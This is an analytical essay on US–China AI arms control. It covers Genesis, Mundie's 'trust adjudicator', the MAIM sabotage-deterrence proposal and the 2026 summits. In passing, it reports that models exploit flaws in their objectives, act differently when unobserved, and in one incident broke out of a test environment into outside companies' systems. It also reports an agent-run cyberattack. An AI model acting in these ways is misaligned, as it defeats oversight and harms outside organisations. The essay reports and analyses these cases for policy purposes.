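*Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI* (Reiss, 2025) discusses two ideas from *Genesis*. One is a supranational body that would license AI production facilities, refine datasets and regulate operations. The other is a protocol under which the United States and China would manage AI's dangers together, much as Kissinger and Allison urged in 2023. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie think humanity has a decade at most to get this right.

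Schmidt was more specific when he discussed the book with Allison at a Harvard forum on 18 November 2024, the day before it came out. He said the most obvious restriction to agree on was a limit on automatic weapons systems, because an AI with direct access to weapons could decide on its own to start a war. He also wanted people to keep strict control of AI that can improve itself, and to stop it once they no longer know what it is doing.

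Either country would give up little by accepting a ban on machines that start wars. It would give up much more by accepting a limit on self-improvement, because Schmidt expects self-improvement to turn a small lead into a very large one. At the same event he said that the United States was falling behind China, although a year earlier he had said it was ahead. A government that believes it is falling behind, and that a small lead can become a very large one, has a strong reason to press on. Allison warned that a country might attack pre-emptively if it feared permanent disadvantage. A shared limit could reduce that fear, but only if each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it.

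The restriction on weapons also needs a clearer definition. Russia Matters reports that both speakers wanted countries to rebuild their defences around autonomous systems, as Ukraine's success with drones suggests. Those countries would then have to decide whether a person must approve every strike or only the launch of a swarm that picks its own targets.

### Reiss's objections and Mundie's answer

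Reiss, a former American envoy to the Northern Ireland peace process, finds the discussion of such cooperation the most interesting part of *Genesis*, but he doubts that the cooperation would work. He asks how a licensing body would ensure compliance and punish violators, and whether a member would still receive the benefits of AI if it wanted to use them to suppress dissent. On the protocol, he points to American controls on chip exports. Even if the two countries agreed, he sees no reason for other states to accept a subordinate position forever.

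Mundie has since described a scheme that responds to some of these objections. In a 2025 Marketplace interview, *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements*, he argued that human-written guidelines would not be enough and that an AI would have to help govern other AIs. Friedman's 2025 New York Times column, *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, relies heavily on Mundie's thinking and gives the details. The United States, China and any country that joined them would put a "trust adjudicator" in every AI system they built. It would check each action before the system carried it out, first against the country's written laws and then, where no law applied, against widely shared moral beliefs. In a small experiment, Mundie and some colleagues used 200 fables from two countries to train a language model in basic moral reasoning.

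Countries that joined would form a zone of trusted AI. Other countries would have to meet the same standards to trade with the zone or connect their systems to it. Three working groups would prepare the technology, the law and the diplomacy, as American and Soviet negotiators once did for nuclear weapons.

This partly answers the questions about compliance and third states. Software would do much of the checking, and violators would be excluded from trade. Third states would have a reason to join, though the two superpowers would still have drafted the rules. But someone would have to verify that no government or company had removed the adjudicator, and users can modify open-weight models. Mundie's reply to the question about dissent is weaker. The adjudicator would begin with each country's own laws, so a government that had outlawed dissent could use AI against dissidents and pass the first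 test. The shared moral beliefs would not protect dissidents, because those beliefs apply only where there is no written law.

The adjudicator also differs from the essay's mediator. The adjudicator would block harmful actions, but laws against theft and murder don't determine where a border should run.

Marketplace asked Mundie why he would not shut AI down, since he and his co-authors prefer a world without AGI to one with a single AGI that is not aligned with humans. He replied that a shutdown would work only if every actor on the planet took part. His own scheme would also have gaps, but he claims only that it could slow uncontrolled development. In 2026 he argued for a narrower start, and the New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* quotes him as saying that the United States and China should cooperate on controlling AI agents that can exploit software flaws, "if only on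 this narrow issue".

### What governments have agreed

Governments have made more progress on human control of weapons than on licensing or self-improving AI. In November 2024, shortly before Schmidt spoke at Harvard, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan (2026), who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China's agreement would set its position apart from Russia's. Earlier in 2024, American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva for their first session dedicated to AI risks, but it produced no significant results.

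Sullivan considers the statement significant because it showed that the two rivals could manage a risk together. Reiss says it falls "miles short" of what the danger requires. They are applying different standards, but the wording supports Reiss's view that much remains to be done. A president with only a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning, and no time to question it, would still be making the decision. The statement also contains no means of verification.

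Progress on other weapons has been slower. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons but have not produced a treaty. They have yet to decide whether any agreement would be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules.

### What reviewers made of Genesis

The reviewers judged *Genesis*, not the essay, so some of their complaints don't apply to the essay. McCluskey (2024), in *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor, found the book "frustratingly abstract and vague" and could not tell whether its authors thought human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy. McCluskey was also suspicious of a sentence about the "days leading up to" the first superintelligence, which implies that it will arrive on a particular date. The essay omits those words and says only that an existential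 security dilemma awaits.

McCluskey thought the weakest passages in *Genesis* were those about current AI, such as a forecast, plausible only around 2021 or 2022, that machines may come to resemble animals in intelligence. The essay has much less about current models, so it mostly avoids this problem. McCluskey still considered the book somewhat important. The book refers to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on the dangers of superintelligence, without criticising them, and Kissinger's reputation could lead politicians and generals to take those dangers more seriously.

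Publishers Weekly (2024) was harsher, calling the book "warmed-over", saying it offered little evidence, and dismissing its advice to develop AI in line with humanity's moral convictions as a "vague cop-out". The complaint about evidence also applies to the essay, which presents many forecasts about weapons as certainties. The review also said the book neglected AI's limitations, but that criticism is weaker now that models have improved.

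The magazine noticed that the book swings between dystopia and utopia. Ferguson's foreword to *Genesis* may explain why, since he hears the two technologists in the book's optimism and Kissinger in its warnings. The New York Journal of Books thought the authors' deference to Kissinger sometimes blunted their questions. Kirkus Reviews found "astute if often oddball insights" and saw a danger in a machine that always makes the correct choice. Citizens might object to giving up their free will, while autocrats might welcome it. The mediator argument has the same problem, because a ruler could present an AI's decision as impartial and forbid anyone to challenge it.

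Other reviewers were more favourable. Ajit Balakrishnan (2024), in India's Business Standard, praised the authors' attempt to balance AI's benefits against its risks, but noted that they were asking a lot of government regulators. Coleman (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, thought the account of companies as quasi-sovereign powers was perhaps the most compelling insight in *Genesis*. Coleman wrote this about a year before the Pentagon moved against Anthropic.

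## From sabotage as deterrence to arms control, 2025 to 2026

Four months after the essay came out, Schmidt co-wrote the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats sabotage as a way to keep the peace and calls the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. The essay and the paper both use Stuxnet as an example. In the essay, states sabotage each other secretly and grow more suspicious, whereas in the paper no state bids for dominance because each knows beforehand that doing so would provoke sabotage.

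### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues see two ways one state's AI project could threaten all the others. The state might build superintelligence and use it to dominate them, or it might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone. Either danger gives rivals a reason to stop the project.

"Superintelligence Strategy" is most concerned about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. It gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a human and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would take a year. The first state to achieve this might keep its lead indefinitely.

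Rivals could respond with increasing force:

1. **Espionage.** Intelligence agencies break into developers' phones, messages and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders steal a model, tamper with its training data or make chips fail more often.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or other weapons hit data centres or their power plants.
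5. **Wider hostilities.** A state attacks many data centres at once or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want states to improve their cyberattacks so that they can stop at the third step, and to build large data centres far from cities in case physical attacks do become necessary.

The threat of sabotage works only while projects remain vulnerable. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie expected states to move their computers into bunkers, but the later paper calls this impractical. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. The paper still proposes that states agree not to try, as they did with missile defences in the ABM Treaty, because even a rumour of a bunker could cause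 alarm.

Each side must also be able to tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. Spying would provide some of this information. The authors would add inspections in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine a data centre's code and report only whether the centre was being used to build a dangerous new model, whereas a human inspector might learn or leak secrets.

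### How it differs from MAD

MAD works by the threat of retaliation, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, because rivals would sabotage the project before its owner could benefit. Since the owner would lose a project rather than its cities, the threat is more believable but less frightening.

Some made-up numbers show how much that matters. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to a state, restraint 3 and a sabotaged bid −2. If rivals stop the project with probability s, a bid is worth 10(1 − s) − 2s on average, or 10 − 12s. Restraint is better only if s is above seven twelfths, about 58 per cent. Rivals with a 70 per cent chance of discovering the project and a 70 per cent chance of disabling it once found would stop it only 49 per cent of the time, so the state would go ahead. If failure meant national destruction, worth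 −100, about a 7 per cent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter the state.

The fifth step adds some punishment, but a state that carried it out would risk a war over something its rival had not yet built.

A short version appeared in TIME as *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. In its main example, China is close to an intelligence recursion and the United States threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centres. According to the article, Xi or Vladimir Putin could be expected to react similarly to an American project. The article also says MAIM should "maintain strategic advantage", which is hard to reconcile with mutual vulnerability, because the United States would have to leave its own most ambitious projects open to Chinese sabotage.

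### Where the threat could fail

One weakness of MAIM is the lack of a clear red line. An intelligence recursion may arrive gradually, which would make it harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous research from research in which AI assists people, but companies could move from one to the other over several years. In an assessment of Anthropic published in November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. A rival government would have to decide whether that speed-up was already enough to justify sabotage.

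The paper recommends that states make the ladder of responses clear in advance and use inspections to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones. It also says a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. That expectation encourages caution, but in practice it would let the most nervous government set the limit for everyone.

A state might also hide its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be difficult, because satellites can spot undeclared data centres and a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would let spies into most AI companies. They add that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. But much of this evidence concerns American companies, and Washington may find it harder to see what Chinese companies are doing. Satellites would also help less if developers learned to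 build powerful models with fewer chips.

Covert sabotage also fails to warn a rival if it looks like a bug. The authors note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives hackers cover, but an ordinary bug may also look like sabotage. The target's scientists would be hunting for threats that might not exist, as Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie feared. A government could prove its abilities by revealing how it had broken in, but the target would then repair the weakness.

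The most serious danger is that a rival would strike early. If a leading project will soon be too strong to stop, a rival's best time to attack is before there is much evidence of the project's purpose. The paper cites Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States, which considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Ferguson similarly worries that China may act first, because the longer it waits, the more it risks an American cyberattack.

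Hendrycks and colleagues reply that cyberattacks, remote data centres and openness would keep a conflict small. They say MAIM needs only a shared understanding of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations. Yet their plan includes inspections, perhaps a joint off-switch, and agreements not to fortify data centres, so the stable version of MAIM depends on a good deal of arms control.

### Schmidt on what changed after *Genesis*

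In November 2025, two years after Kissinger's death, Schmidt, in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, listed three advances that had made the dangers in *Genesis* more urgent:

- **Reasoning.** OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, learned to work through problems step by step. The same training can teach a model to exploit flaws in its objectives, and researchers have recorded models behaving differently when they believe nobody is watching.
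- **Agents.** In October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet could carry out plans on a computer, such as comparing hotels and booking a holiday.
- **Open-weight models.** In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1.

The first two came out shortly before *Genesis*, but after Kissinger had finished his part. Schmidt is mainly concerned about the combination of reasoning models that can devise a plan, agents that can carry it out, and open weights that put both beyond any government's control. He gives the example of an attacker who uses AI to cut a city's power temporarily and then cannot stop what the system has started. Anthropic, in which Schmidt has invested, had just reported a large cyberattack that its Claude Code tool carried out with little human help.

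MAIM offers little protection here, because governments cannot deter attackers they cannot identify. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore proposes a separate policy for criminals and terrorists. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, and countries would agree not to release models that match expert virologists. Schmidt points out in TIME that nuclear powers restricted exports of uranium and plutonium, whereas no equivalent mechanism limits the spread of AI.

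### Secrecy and speed in 2026

The 2024 essay predicted that AI developers would hide their work and put speed before safety. METR's assessment supports the first prediction. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. But Anthropic also gave an outside evaluator access to internal data and let it publish its conclusions, which is more open than the essay suggested developers would be. Rivals now know that Anthropic has accelerated but not how. This may be the worst combination for a security dilemma, because they have a reason to hurry but don't know how far behind they are.

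There is also evidence of openness after accidents. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, published a report on the incident.

American policy has mostly favoured speed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced an "AI acceleration strategy" for the armed forces. Ferguson reports that in May President Donald Trump postponed an order on reviewing advanced models because it might get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary government review 30 days before release.

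The clearest evidence against the essay's prediction came on 30 November, when Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making the model do what people intend). Although six weeks is short and a delay is easier for a company near the front, Anthropic still chose to wait.

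### Ferguson's case for arms control

In June 2026 Ferguson called for a new détente based on AI arms control. His most original argument is that China should want talks now because it is behind the United States and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. During the Cold War, he writes, the Soviet Union was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces.

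This reverses the usual view that arms control requires parity, and it is plausible if Beijing fears an attack more than it resents being second. But a country that is behind has less to offer, and the United States has less reason to make concessions. In May 2026 Anthropic urged policymakers to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months and said that stronger export restrictions could give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

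Ferguson argues that Washington has a financial reason to negotiate. Since 2024 the United States has spent more on interest than on defence, and he cites projections that interest payments will be twice the defence budget by 2036. He therefore thinks an uncontrolled arms race would be against American interests. He also wants the leading companies to sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public.

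He mainly proposes that the two countries use their joint dominance in AI to set up a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which separated the states that had the bomb from those that promised not to build it. But China had no such model in June 2026, so a ban on new owners would have barred it from having one, and it would have been very unlikely to agree to enforce that ban.

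The alternative is to wait until China catches up, but Anthropic estimated that open-source models and foreign developers would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Once someone publishes the weights of such a model, governments cannot recall the copies. Ferguson's regime would therefore have to begin after China had a comparable model but before anyone released one openly. Washington could avoid this constraint only by letting China build a comparable model under agreed conditions, which it has shown no sign of wanting to do.

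### The AI empires essay

Schmidt published another article in Foreign Affairs on 20 October 2026, with Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute. They argue that China and the United States have built a new type of empire, in which other countries depend on them for chips, models and computing power. A government may provide public services with a model it cannot inspect, and a company may build a product on an online service whose owner could raise the price or withdraw it overnight.

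America has the best chips, the best models and deep capital markets, but an ageing electricity grid. China has plenty of power and strong manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips. The authors think the contest between them may depend less on who builds AGI first than on who can afford to keep competing.

Their historical example is HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany could compete on nearly equal terms. Britain doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914 while also introducing old-age pensions. The authors conclude that a great power can probably manage two of technological leadership, global military commitments and generous welfare, but not all three.

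This is a considerable change from the 2024 essay, which warned that there might be no second place. If the race is a long test of finances, a country that falls behind can recover, and restraint has a better chance of lasting. The Dreadnought example also weakens the idea of a permanent lead, because the leader's own breakthrough erased most of its advantage. It does not rule out a permanent lead in AI, however, because AI systems, unlike battleships, might design their own successors.

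The economist Andrew Watt thinks the authors misunderstand debt. He argues that a country that borrows in its own currency may have to spend carefully, but that the debt is not a "crushing burden" on it. He distinguishes debt from real limits such as labour, materials and energy, and considers China's electricity supply a fundamental advantage. His point weakens the authors' account of national decline more than their comparison of resources, because neither Washington nor Beijing can create power stations or chips simply by issuing money.

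The authors also return to the danger of war over Taiwan's chip industry. According to the Chinese website Huxiu, their remedy is arms control that would limit models whose abilities in cyberattack or biological design exceed agreed thresholds, and set conditions for releasing them. Huxiu adds that compliance would be hard to supervise. These limits would target particular dangers and leave both countries free to compete in other areas, so they might be easier to accept than a ban on superintelligence.

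### Singer's smaller steps

*The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) argues against starting with a comprehensive treaty. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, points out that the two countries do not yet agree on which risks are most serious and that neither has reliable tools for judging whether a model is safe. He also rejects the opposite view, that talks are pointless until China is desperate.

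Singer proposes narrower agreements on extreme risks, crisis management and verification tools. Experts could compare how they test large numbers of models and stop them from escaping their test environments, without revealing how they provoke dangerous behaviour. American officials and companies could explain the broad criteria they used to decide who should have access to Mythos. He adds that if an American model accidentally attacked a Chinese company, Beijing would want an explanation from Washington.

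Ferguson's regime would need the tools that Singer wants to develop, since neither side could enforce a limit on dangerous models without a trusted way to measure the danger. The weakness of Singer's approach is that agreements that build trust step by step could take years, while open models may match Mythos much sooner. Singer recognises part of this problem and warns that rules based only on what both sides can accept today may soon be obsolete.

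### US–China talks in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials expected the talks to give Washington a better view of China's progress and weaknesses. China could learn the same about America. Under MAIM, this knowledge would be useful to both sides, since each needs to know what it is deterring.

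The two sides went further when Xi visited Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text referred to AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks cover only AI more intelligent than humans. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

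The incident channel closely fits Singer's approach. It could help each government tell an accident from an attack, and the difficulty of doing so is one of the problems that make MAIM dangerous. The channel does not limit what either country may build.

At their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence without defining it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also spoke against global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

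The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Both are weak when people have no time to question a machine's advice.

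Washington tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs could test the détente. As in 1972, pressure did not prevent a summit. Nixon and the Soviet leaders agreed to limit weapons at theirs, while on AI Xi has so far obtained a dialogue, a channel for incidents and some general promises. The Shenzhen talks also covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, which may give Beijing a stronger reason to keep talking.
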